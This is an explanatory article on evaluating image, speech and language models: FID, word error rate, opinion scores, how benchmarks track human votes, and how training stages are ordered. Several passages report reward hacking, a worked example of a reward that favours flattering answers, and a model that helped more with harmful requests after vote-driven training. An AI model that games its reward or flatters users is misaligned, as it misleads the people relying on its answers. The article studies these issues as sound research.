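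Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. The standard deviations are 1 and 2, so the distance is 1 + 1 + 4 − 2 × 1 × 2 = 2. Half of it comes from the difference in means and half from the difference in spread.

A low FID does not necessarily mean that people will like the images. FID compares sets of images, so it does not measure the quality of an individual image or how well it matches its prompt. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) points out that a poor score can mean that the images are unrealistic or too similar, and that the score does not show which. FID also relies on features from Inception, a network trained to recognise categories. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues found that they could lower FID substantially without improving the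 images, by matching how often Inception assigned each category to generated and real images.

FID also depends on which real images are used for comparison. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 more steps to refine its pictures. The pictures' ImageReward scores rose, but their FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, got worse. Two-thirds of the increase in FID lay along one direction in the feature space, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. The extra steps had made the images simpler, while COCO photographs are often cluttered. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) tested six collections of real images and found that the more varied the collection, the more likely FID was to get worse as images improved.

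In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) measured how much automatic metrics disagree with people. They showed more than 1,000 paid participants one image at a time and asked whether it was real or generated. The 207,000 responses covered 41 models trained on four image collections. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, fooled people most often on three of the collections and tied with other types on the fourth, a collection of faces. Yet FID often ranked them below older generators called GANs. None of the 17 automatic metrics tested in their usual form correlated strongly with people's judgements. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that learns from unlabelled images, removed most of the disagreement. The study measured how real the images looked, not how much people liked them.

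FID can no longer show how close generators are to real photographs, either. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that real photographs held back from the ImageNet collection score 1.68 against the rest. Many recent generators score better, at about 1.5 or lower, and they reached 0.72 by training a generator to reduce FID directly. Yet people can still tell generated images from real ones. *i1* uses five benchmarks that are common in recent technical reports on image models, and FID isn't among them.

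### Word error rate and mean opinion score

To check whether a synthetic voice says the right words, developers have it read a text aloud, transcribe the recording with speech-recognition software and compare the two:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of words replaced by others, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number in the original text. If speech recognition software transcribes a generated recording of "your table is booked for nine" as "your table is booked for five", the rate is 1/6, or 17%. Losing the word "is" would give the same rate, although only the first mistake changes the time of the booking. The software may also have transcribed a clear recording wrongly, and a flat, robotic voice can score a perfect 0%.

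For the voice's other qualities, listeners usually rate recordings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the average is the mean opinion score. Some listeners are harsher than others, so *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) estimates how far each listener's ratings usually are from other listeners' ratings and subtracts the difference. If a listener typically rates half a point lower than the others, half a point is added to each of that listener's ratings.

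Automatic measures and listener ratings can improve together. *Ready to Speak* (2026) trains language models to write text that speech systems can read aloud easily, such as "three dollars and forty-five cents" instead of "$3.45". Text that scored better on the paper's automatic measure of this quality led to fewer transcription errors and higher listener ratings.

### Why the same recording gets different scores

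Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale whatever they hear, which is called range-equalizing bias. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) took recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesisers, that listeners had rated in one large test. They ran new tests with only the top half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth of the sources. In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 sources, but new listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s. The lowest-ranked of the 11 scored 1.28 points lower than before with the same recordings.

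Chance explains little of that fall. The original score was the average of 304 ratings, so if ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, its standard error was about 0.06. The new listeners weren't simply harsher either, since some of the best sources scored slightly higher than before. Listeners still gave high ratings more often than low ones, which suggests they kept some sense of absolute quality.

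Published scores from different tests are not comparable. The speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The tests differed in many ways, and the presence of better systems may have lowered its score. A new system that scores 4.2 in its own developers' test could be worse than one that scored 3.9 elsewhere.

Even the measured gap between two systems depends on which others are in the test. The original test found significant differences in only 2 of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11 sources, while a test of those 11 alone found them in 25. Researchers who want to compare two good systems should therefore have the same listeners rate both, without including much weaker systems in the test. *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) also suggests including natural speech as a reference. This helps, but Cooper and Yamagishi cite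 earlier work in which scores shifted when the other recordings changed, even though the reference recordings stayed the same.

### Sounding human and being good to talk to

The question put to listeners also matters. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that researchers often report a test of "naturalness" after asking listeners something else. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, measured how much the wording can change the result. They took 120 replies that actors had improvised as customer-service staff and had six commercial systems speak the same words. Listeners heard two versions of each reply. The researchers asked half of them which version sounded more like a real person, and the other half which one they would rather talk to.

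| System | Chance of beating an average system on sounding human | Chance of beating an average system on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

The change for ElevenLabs could be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. In a second study, listeners compared the systems with the actors' own recordings. They chose the system 19% of the time when asked which sounded human, and 36% of the time when asked which they would rather talk to. Listeners preferred Cartesia, the highest-rated system on the latter question, about as often as the actors, at 49% (95% confidence interval 42% to 57%). A company choosing a voice for its phone line would do better to ask which voice people would rather talk to.

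A speech evaluation should also test several voices per system. In this study, each system had eight voices, and the variation among one system's voices was about three-quarters as large as the variation between systems. If evaluators hear only one voice per system, they can easily mistake a good voice for a good system.

Girard and colleagues tested UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA, three networks trained to predict how natural people will find a recording, and none reliably predicted which voice people would rather talk to. Higher UTMOS and UTMOSv2 scores were correlated with sounding less human, and all three networks rated the actors below every synthetic system. Cooper and Yamagishi had warned that predictors trained on tests with a wide range of quality would have difficulty ranking good systems. That could explain predictions no better than chance, but not why real people scored lowest. The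 predictors may give higher scores to clean, even speech, which improvising actors don't always produce.

General-purpose model judges can misjudge voices too. For *ASTRA* (2026), a training simulator for air traffic controllers, 21 aviation staff and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated three synthetic voices. The staff gave XTTS 3.71, Orpheus 3.70 and CSM 3.21, while Gemini gave XTTS 3.37. Gemini differed most from the staff on XTTS, one of the two voices they liked best. Such an uneven gap could change how the voices rank, whereas equal harshness on every voice would not.

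## Whether benchmark scores predict human preference

A developer can run many benchmarks overnight, while a preference study may need thousands of votes. If benchmark scores predicted which models people prefer, developers could skip many of those studies. Researchers usually test this by ranking a set of models by benchmark score and by human rating, then calculating how closely the two rankings match.

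Suppose five models have these results:

| Model | Benchmark score | Benchmark rank | Arena rating | Arena rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 1 | 1,440 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 82% | 2 | 1,455 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 65% | 3 | 1,380 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 48% | 4 | 1,290 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 30% | 5 | 1,150 | 5 | 0 |

When no models tie, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

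where d is each model's difference in rank and n is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The scale runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Another measure, Kendall's tau, counts pairs of models. Nine of the ten possible pairs have the same order in both rankings and one doesn't, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

A benchmark can correlate strongly with human preference and still pick the wrong model as the best. Suppose a benchmark ranks five models, A to E, in the same order as human raters, except that it swaps the top two, A and B. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is 0.9, but a company that wants the best model will be choosing between A and B, the only pair the benchmark gets wrong. Most of the agreement comes from easy pairs such as A and E. Among the top three models alone, ρ is 0.5.

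### Why the choice of models matters

The same problem affects larger samples. Suppose scores and ratings correlate at 0.9 across models of every size, with a linear relationship and even scatter. Among models whose scores are only a fifth as spread out, the correlation would be about 0.38. It would be lower because these models differ less from one another, even though the benchmark would be no worse than before.

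The choice of models can reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) compared MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about stories). Their correlation was about 0.5 across a wide range of model sizes but −0.64 within a selected group of 188 models, largely because the group had a different mix of sizes.

Models with similar scores can also change places even when the overall correlation is very high. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes at a company. Across 12 models, its ranking correlated at 0.92 with a ranking based on real changes. One model ranked second on the benchmark but fifth on the real changes, because the models ranked fourth to eighth on the real changes had almost equal scores. Leaving out two changes at American banks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

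A longer benchmark makes comparisons between models more reliable, but it helps least when the models are close. *STRABLE* (2026) proves that the expected disagreement between two benchmarks of equal size shrinks exponentially as both grow. In the limit of large benchmarks, the rate depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart.

### Four Llama 2 models

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, found mostly strong correlations between benchmark scores and human ratings, but they tested only four models. These were chat models from Meta's older Llama 2 family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Paid annotators compared each model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale, across 11,291 single-turn dialogues and 2,081 longer ones. At least three people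 judged each comparison. The researchers then correlated the ratings, divided into 55 categories and subcategories, with scores on 160 benchmarks.

HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and parts of MMLU were among the best predictors of human ratings. Ratings for language assistance and open question answering were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks. On safety prompts, and on prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful replies, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into breaking rules, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor.

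The four models differed mainly in size, and larger models usually do better at most things. Any two measures that rise with size will correlate strongly, even if they are otherwise largely unrelated. The models also had similar training, so the study could provide little evidence about what happens when a weaker model writes in a style people like.

Four models can appear in only 24 different orders, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human one exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 8,800 correlations (160 × 55). If all the benchmark rankings had been random, about 370 would still have matched perfectly. They also found that three underlying dimensions accounted for the whole table of correlations, and they interpreted these as different kinds of performance. But with four models there can be at most three dimensions, because four scores can differ from their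 average in only three independent ways.

They also used three of the models to predict the fourth's ratings from its benchmark scores. Most predictions were close, but they warn that the sample is too small to assume this would work for other models.

Newer samples with more models give more mixed results. In the data that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, French arena votes correlated at 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, but at only 0.42 with LiveBench, a broad test with regularly updated questions, across 17 models. The correlation with Aider Polyglot, a coding test, was 0.38 across ten models. The French ranking correlated at 0.79 with LMArena's on the 49 models they shared. GPQA may therefore predict French votes almost as well as another arena does, although the two comparisons used different sets of models.

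### RSI Arena: ten models from one base

RSI Arena, an October 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, compared ten models that AI agents had trained from the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Each agent chose its own data and methods and had up to six days, 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 of credit for its own model calls. All ten agents fine-tuned their models on public examples of good answers, and six added preference tuning.

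The researchers measured progress toward NVIDIA's own assistant, NVIDIA Instruct:

progress = 100 × (model's score − base score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score − base score)

On GPQA, for example, the base model scored 14.6, NVIDIA Instruct 66.0 and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra 46.0. The Astra-trained model closed 31.4 points of the 51.4-point gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct, or 61%. Each model was tested on 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and four for safety. The Astra-trained model's overall progress is the median of this percentage over the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than ten points.

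The human ratings use 795 blind votes that passed checks for careless voting and came from comparisons without web search.

| Model trained by | Benchmark progress | AIME | WildBench | Rating | Style-controlled rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 20.0 | −7.4 | 1,161 | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 11.2 | −13.4 | 1,043 | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 0.0 | −16.3 | 992 | 1,025 |
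| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 6.7 | −13.7 | 1,064 | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 6.7 | −14.9 | 983 | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 0.0 | −26.9 | 962 | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 10.4 | −17.5 | 967 | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 66.7 | −28.7 | 913 | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 0.0 | −24.5 | 936 | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 10.0 | −27.2 | 796 | 887 |
| *NVIDIA Instruct (reference)* | 100% | 21.7 | −3.7 | 1,182 | 1,094 |

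Across the ten agents' models, benchmark progress correlated with the ratings at 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. Among individual benchmarks, the correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, 0.85 for Arena-Hard and 0.82 for SciCode, a scientific coding test, but only 0.10 for AIME and −0.30 for HMMT, both mathematics competitions. The Muse-trained model had by far the best AIME score but ranked eighth of the ten in the ratings with style control and ninth without it.

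WildBench, however, uses a model judge to rate answers to real users' requests, so it is not an objective benchmark. Its 0.95 is good evidence that a model judge can predict these votes, but it doesn't show that correct answers win them. The questions were also similar, because WildBench takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied most of the ready-made questions voters could use.

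Huang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks and human votes measure different things. Most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format, while voters asked their own questions, judged whole answers, and preferred answers that were complete and detailed. A model that reasons for longer before giving a short final answer can therefore score higher on a benchmark but receive fewer votes.

The Muse-trained model also had different token limits in the two evaluations. Its correct AIME answers took a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning, but the arena allowed only 2,048 tokens per answer. In 8.6% of its arena answers, the reasoning used up the limit and the software had to prompt the model for a final answer. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from the test conditions, and a higher limit might have improved the model's rating.

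Removing this one model raises the AIME correlation in the published scores from 0.10 to 0.45. GPQA's correlation of 0.77 is fragile too, because two of the three lowest-rated models lost most of their GPQA marks by leaving out the required final line.

With only ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation of 0.73 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 0.9. The median length of a model's answers correlated with its rating at 0.78, so length alone predicted the votes about as well as the 12 benchmarks did.

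### After the agents saw the votes

In the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, along with the votes. Each agent had three more days and about 500 more hours of processor time. People then voted on the ten new models in a separate arena. NVIDIA Instruct appeared unchanged in both arenas, so Huang and colleagues compared each model's gap to it before and after the second stage.

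Eight of the ten models narrowed the style-controlled gap, and the median gain was 28 rating points. The median gain in benchmark progress was only two percentage points. Changes in ratings and benchmark progress were unrelated (ρ = −0.19). The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 rating points as its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, but its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points. The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 rating points but lost 18 percentage points of benchmark progress, mostly because scoring programs could no longer read many of its answers. It also gave far more help with harmful requests, and its score on StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

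It is not clear how much of the improvement came from the votes, because the agents also had extra time for other training. MiniMax's agent did not train on its votes, yet its model had the third-largest gain.

The eight-of-ten result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every gap depends on NVIDIA Instruct's rating. In the first arena, that rating was 1,094, with a 95% confidence interval of 990 to 1,200. If it was 30 points too high by chance, all ten models would later have appeared to gain 30 points. The DeepSeek-trained model's improvement is more convincing, because it also rose from tenth to third among the agents' models.

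An error in the reference would shift all ten gains equally, so it can't explain the correlation of −0.19. That figure is also imprecise, with an interval from about −0.7 to 0.5. Most models' benchmark progress changed by only a few points, which left little variation to compare with the ratings. The correlation between progress and style-controlled ratings also fell between the two stages, from 0.72 to 0.30, but ten models are too few to rule out chance. The study shows that a model can win many more votes without doing much better on benchmarks, but it can't show that votes and benchmark scores are generally unrelated.

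### Which skills arena votes reflect

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied which abilities are associated with higher Chatbot Arena ratings. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and used factor analysis to sort the tasks into eight groups, which they called skills and named with help from language models. They then compared each skill with the Arena ratings of the 13 models that appeared in both datasets.

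| Skill | Correlation with Arena rating |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | 0.70 |
| Specialist question answering | 0.65 |
| Understanding long documents | 0.42 |
| Social and ethical judgement | 0.39 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 0.29 |
| Following instructions | 0.25 |
| Precision and faithfulness to a text | 0.12 |
| Entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias | −0.81 |

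Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters reward broad comprehension and confident recall, and undervalue precision and deep reasoning, which take effort to check. This is plausible, since people in other studies often missed factual errors. But with 13 models, only correlations stronger than about 0.56 can be distinguished from chance, so the table gives clear results for only three skills. The paper reports a p-value of 0.041 for long documents, but a correlation of 0.42 across 13 models should give about 0.15.

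They suggest the −0.81 arises because models that are careful about logic and bias give cautious, rigid answers that voters dislike. The mix of models could also explain it. Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala, both small and old, did especially well on this skill. If models like these are among the 13, voters may have disliked them for other reasons.

The average of the eight skill scores from the factor analysis correlated with Arena ratings at 0.73, while a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86. The factor analysis therefore doesn't help predict ratings, but it is more useful for comparing models that voters like about equally. For example, two models with ratings of 1,322 and 1,316 had very different strengths.

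### When a benchmark can replace a preference study

A benchmark can stand in for a preference study when the models differ widely and the tasks resemble what users will ask for. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated above 0.80 with rankings from a Basque arena. The correlation was stronger for tests written in Basque than for those translated from English. Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), scores on Estonian exam questions correlated at 0.86 with human ratings. A developer could reasonably use tests like these to discard weak models before paying for human votes.

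Benchmarks with model judges come closer to a preference study, but they can't reliably separate strong competitors either. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, examined Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares every model's answers with those of one fixed opponent. They ranked 22 models against each possible opponent in turn. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena averaged 0.48, so about 74% of model pairs were in the same order.

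The strongest opponent, OpenAI's o3, gave the worst result, a tau of 0.32. It beat every other model on about two-thirds of the prompts, and those prompts gave no information about which of the losers was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that, with o3 as the opponent, detecting a 55% to 45% difference between two models would take 1,372 prompts, while the benchmark has 750. Using a mid-strength opponent would take fewer prompts, but still more than 750.

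Developers can also give more weight to the benchmark questions that best predict preferences. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested this on results from more than 4,000 models. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the ordinary average of five benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.15 with a helpfulness ranking. Weights learned from smaller models raised the correlation to 0.71. However, the helpfulness ranking came from a reward model rather than directly from people, and with another reward model the same method reached only 0.33. The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well, and few developers could collect human ratings for that many models.

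Votes can't replace a specialised benchmark either. In *RehearsalBench*, LMArena's text ranking correctly ordered only 60% of model pairs by their ability to predict real changes at companies. Ranking the models by price did slightly better, at 67%.

A benchmark is least useful for choosing between two similar models, or for judging an update that mainly changes how a model writes. It also can't show that a popular update is safe unless the benchmark tests safety directly. Developers can check a benchmark against pairs of their own earlier models that have both scores and votes. They should use pairs whose scores were about as close as those of the models they are now comparing. If the higher-scoring model won the vote in only slightly more than half of those pairs, they need a new preference study.

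## The order of capability training and preference tuning

Developers train a model to give correct answers and to give answers people like. Both kinds of training change the same parameters, so each can undo some of the other's effects. Most developers train skills first and style late, though recent technical reports differ on how late.

### What each stage adds

Pretraining gives a model knowledge and fluency, and fine-tuning on examples then teaches it to answer in a usable form. NVIDIA had never trained the end-of-turn marker in the base model that Huang and colleagues gave to their ten agents, so the model did not end its answers, and every agent had to teach its copy to stop.

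Reinforcement learning comes later because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and software scores each answer relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a maths problem, and the 4 correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed, so its reward stayed flat. After the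 model was fine-tuned on a few hundred well-formed examples, some of its queries passed and training began to work with the same reward function.

Reinforcement learning can improve a base model that already succeeds occasionally, without training it on examples first. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from its base model, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

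Preference tuning can address problems that earlier training stages leave. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon project in which answers grew longer during the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. None of those stages checked the final answers for harmful or incoherent content. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning for models that mainly reason or act as agents.

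### Published orders in 2025 and 2026

To train R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of conversational examples. It then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning, fine-tuned again on a mixture that included writing, and finished with reinforcement learning that rewarded correctness, helpfulness and safety. This last stage took 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400. It had found that longer exposure to these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

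The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar sequence. The second round of fine-tuning taught the model to answer with or without written-out reasoning. The final stage trained it on more than 20 kinds of task, using rule-based checks, comparisons with a reference answer and a reward model trained on human preferences to score its answers.

Newer reports vary more. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training chat and style last, as Amazon did a few months later. NVIDIA put preference tuning early in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) because it made answers less wordy and repetitive, which left more of a limited answer length for reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved it to the middle. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models separately and then merged their skills into one model.

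| Model | Stages after pretraining | Place of preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Examples; reasoning; more examples; mixed rewards | End of the last stage |
| Qwen3 (May 2025) | Examples; reasoning; more examples; mixed rewards | Part of the last stage |
| Nemotron-Cascade (December 2025) | Examples; preferences; instruction following; maths; code; software engineering | Straight after the examples |
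| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (March 2026) | Examples; instruction following; science questions and tool use; merging of skills; preferences; long documents; code; software engineering | Middle |
| ZAYA1-8B (May 2026) | Examples; three stages of maths, puzzles and code; chat and style | Last |
| DeepSeek-V4 (June 2026) | Separate specialists, each with examples and then rewards; merging | Rubric-based rewards before merging |
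| Rufus-Air (September 2026) | Examples; reasoning; code; instruction following; three agent stages; preferences | Last |

Real development is less linear than the table suggests. For the model in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), developers added successful answers from early reinforcement learning runs to the fine-tuning examples. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes recipes that alternate continuously between training on examples and training on rewards. These recipes can fail if the two push the parameters in conflicting directions. Developers also continue post-training after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training.

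Knowing the order of training stages isn't enough to reproduce a model. The ZAYA1-8B report omits details of individual fine-tuning datasets, and DeepSeek's account of merging gives a formula with a weight for each specialist but not the values. OpenAI acknowledges that how it weights reward signals affects its models' behavior, but it has not published the weighting.

### Why preferences usually come late

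The main argument for training capabilities first is that some rewards are easier to game than others. A good set of unit tests is hard to game, while a reward model only predicts what people will like. Chang and colleagues therefore put reasoning and code near the start and preference tuning at the end, which gave the model less time to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They trained instruction following early even though its reward came from a model judge, because the model already followed instructions fairly well and had little room to game the judge.

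Changing style also seems to take little training. Rufus-Air's preference stage took 29 steps, and NVIDIA's in Nemotron-Cascade 2 took about 30, compared with about 180 for instruction following. During this stage, Rufus-Air's win rate on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge, rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. That was still below the 60.3% scored by GLM-4.5-Air, another model built from the same base. Because preference tuning is so short, it makes sense to do it after any training that might disturb style.

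There is less evidence that late capability training undoes style. Yang and colleagues found that training on strict instruction following could lower Arena-Hard scores, while their preference tuning hardly affected instruction following, so they trained instruction following first. In DeepSeek's pipeline, the first reasoning stage lowered the Arena-Hard score from 77.0% to 73.2% but raised the score on AlpacaEval, which also uses a model as the judge, from 50.1% to 55.8%. Nemotron-Cascade 2 went through three more capability stages after preference tuning and still scored 78.7% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, which suggests that late training on code doesn't have to ruin a model's writing.

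### Why some developers train both together

Late tuning can also weaken skills a model learned earlier. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for its 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three training stages, with written-out reasoning turned on.

| Test | After reasoning training | After the second fine-tuning | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
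| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

The Qwen team accepted losses in maths and code in exchange for a more versatile model. The AIME score fell by 2.4 points, less than the value of one of the 30 problems. The team normally ran the model on each problem 64 times, so random variation between attempts would give this difference a standard error of at most about 1.2 points. The model probably did get slightly worse at these particular problems, but 30 problems are too few to show how much mathematical skill it lost.

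The model lost 1.9 of the 2.4 points it dropped on AIME during the second fine-tuning, before the final stage introduced preference rewards, so preference tuning wasn't the main cause. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills. If so, any broad training could have weakened them too, whether or not it concerned style.

DeepSeek-R1's final stage avoided this trade-off, raising AlpacaEval from 62.1% to 87.6% and AIME from 78.1% to 79.8%. DeepSeek kept the correctness rewards for maths and code in that stage, whereas Qwen's final stage focused on instructions, format, preferences and tool use. This difference may explain why only Qwen's maths score fell, and it is the best argument for joint training. However, the two models also differed in size, data and amount of training.

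Joint training has practical drawbacks. Checking a long program can take much longer than checking a multiple-choice answer, so the slowest task may hold up a mixed batch. Yang and colleagues mixed tasks only when the answers were similar in length and took about as long to check, and when joint training did not lower scores. Training the other tasks separately also let them choose settings for each one.

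### Experiments that vary the order

Most of this evidence comes from developers describing recipes that worked for them. NVIDIA's two recipes put preference tuning in different places, but the second also had better examples and more varied tasks, so comparing the finished models can't isolate the effect of order. Yang and colleagues say that no order is best for every model. Chang and colleagues say that their recipe worked, but that they haven't shown it to be optimal. They did test one part of it, and found that instruction-following training helped more after reasoning training than when applied directly to the fine-tuned model.

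*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) varied the order in which small language models were trained on social tasks such as bargaining, job interviews and scheduling. The researchers measured how training on one task affected the others and used the results to plan an order. The planned order did better than a random order, which scored 0.584, and a deliberately unfavourable one, which scored 0.562. The results also show that later stages can improve an early skill. Scheduling came first in the planned order, yet the finished model scored 0.742 on it, compared with 0.540 for a model trained on scheduling alone.

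That experiment shows that order can matter, but it compared one social skill with another, not capability with style. A direct test would train two copies of the same model with the same data and number of steps in each stage, changing only whether capability training or preference tuning came first. Without such tests, the case for either order rests mainly on current practice.

### Reward minus a penalty for change

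When developers tune a model on a reward, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, includes this penalty in the standard recipe for preference tuning. Training tries to maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and θ stands for the parameters that training can change. The model being trained is π_θ, and the reference model, π_ref, is usually a copy saved before the stage began. The reward is r(x, y), and E means its average over the prompts and the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained model's probabilities for answers differ from the reference model's, and is zero when they are identical. β sets the penalty for each unit of difference.

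Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a plain one with a reward of 0.6 and a flattering one with a reward of 0.8. The reference model gives each a 50% chance. If the new model flatters with probability p, then

KL = p × ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.5)

| Chance of flattery | Average reward | KL | Objective with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 88% | 0.776 | 0.326 | 0.743 |
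| 100% | 0.800 | 0.693 | 0.731 |

With no penalty, the best choice would be to flatter every time. The best rate of flattery falls to 88% with β = 0.1 and to 55% with β = 1. The penalty therefore limits both the damage from a mistaken reward and the benefit from a good one.

Developers set the penalty very differently. In the first reasoning stage for R1, DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's movement but didn't limit how far it could get from its starting point. Yang and colleagues generally left the penalty out but used a β of 0.03 for preference tuning, to protect the model's other skills. A stronger penalty suits a reward that is easier to game, though values of β from different projects are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

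The penalty is also limited because developers normally calculate it only on the prompts used in that stage. If those are all requests for advice, the model's answers to maths problems can change a great deal without adding to the penalty.

### InstructGPT and the loss of skill

The best-known case of skill loss is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by tuning GPT-3 on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of much larger models without this tuning. But OpenAI also found lower scores on several tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss it called an alignment tax. Increasing β did not fully restore the scores. OpenAI got better results by also training the model to predict ordinary text from its pretraining data during reinforcement learning, which greatly reduced the losses without making people like the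 answers less.

Qwen3's second fine-tuning used a newer form of replay. The team had the model answer problems from its first fine-tuning stage again and added selected answers to the new examples, so that the training data still included the model's own style of reasoning. The AIME score still fell by 1.9 points. It might have fallen further without replay, but the report includes no run without it.

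Averaging weights is a cheaper remedy. A developer takes the model from before and after tuning and averages each parameter:

θ_merged = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

If a parameter was 0.20 before tuning and 0.30 after, α = 0.5 gives 0.25. The developer can try several values of α without further training and keep the one with the best balance of skill and style. But a network's behaviour isn't a simple sum of its parameters, so the halfway model may not have half of each model's strengths. *DeepSeek-V4* cites the performance lost in merging weights as a reason to use another method, though its description of that method gives no figures for the loss.

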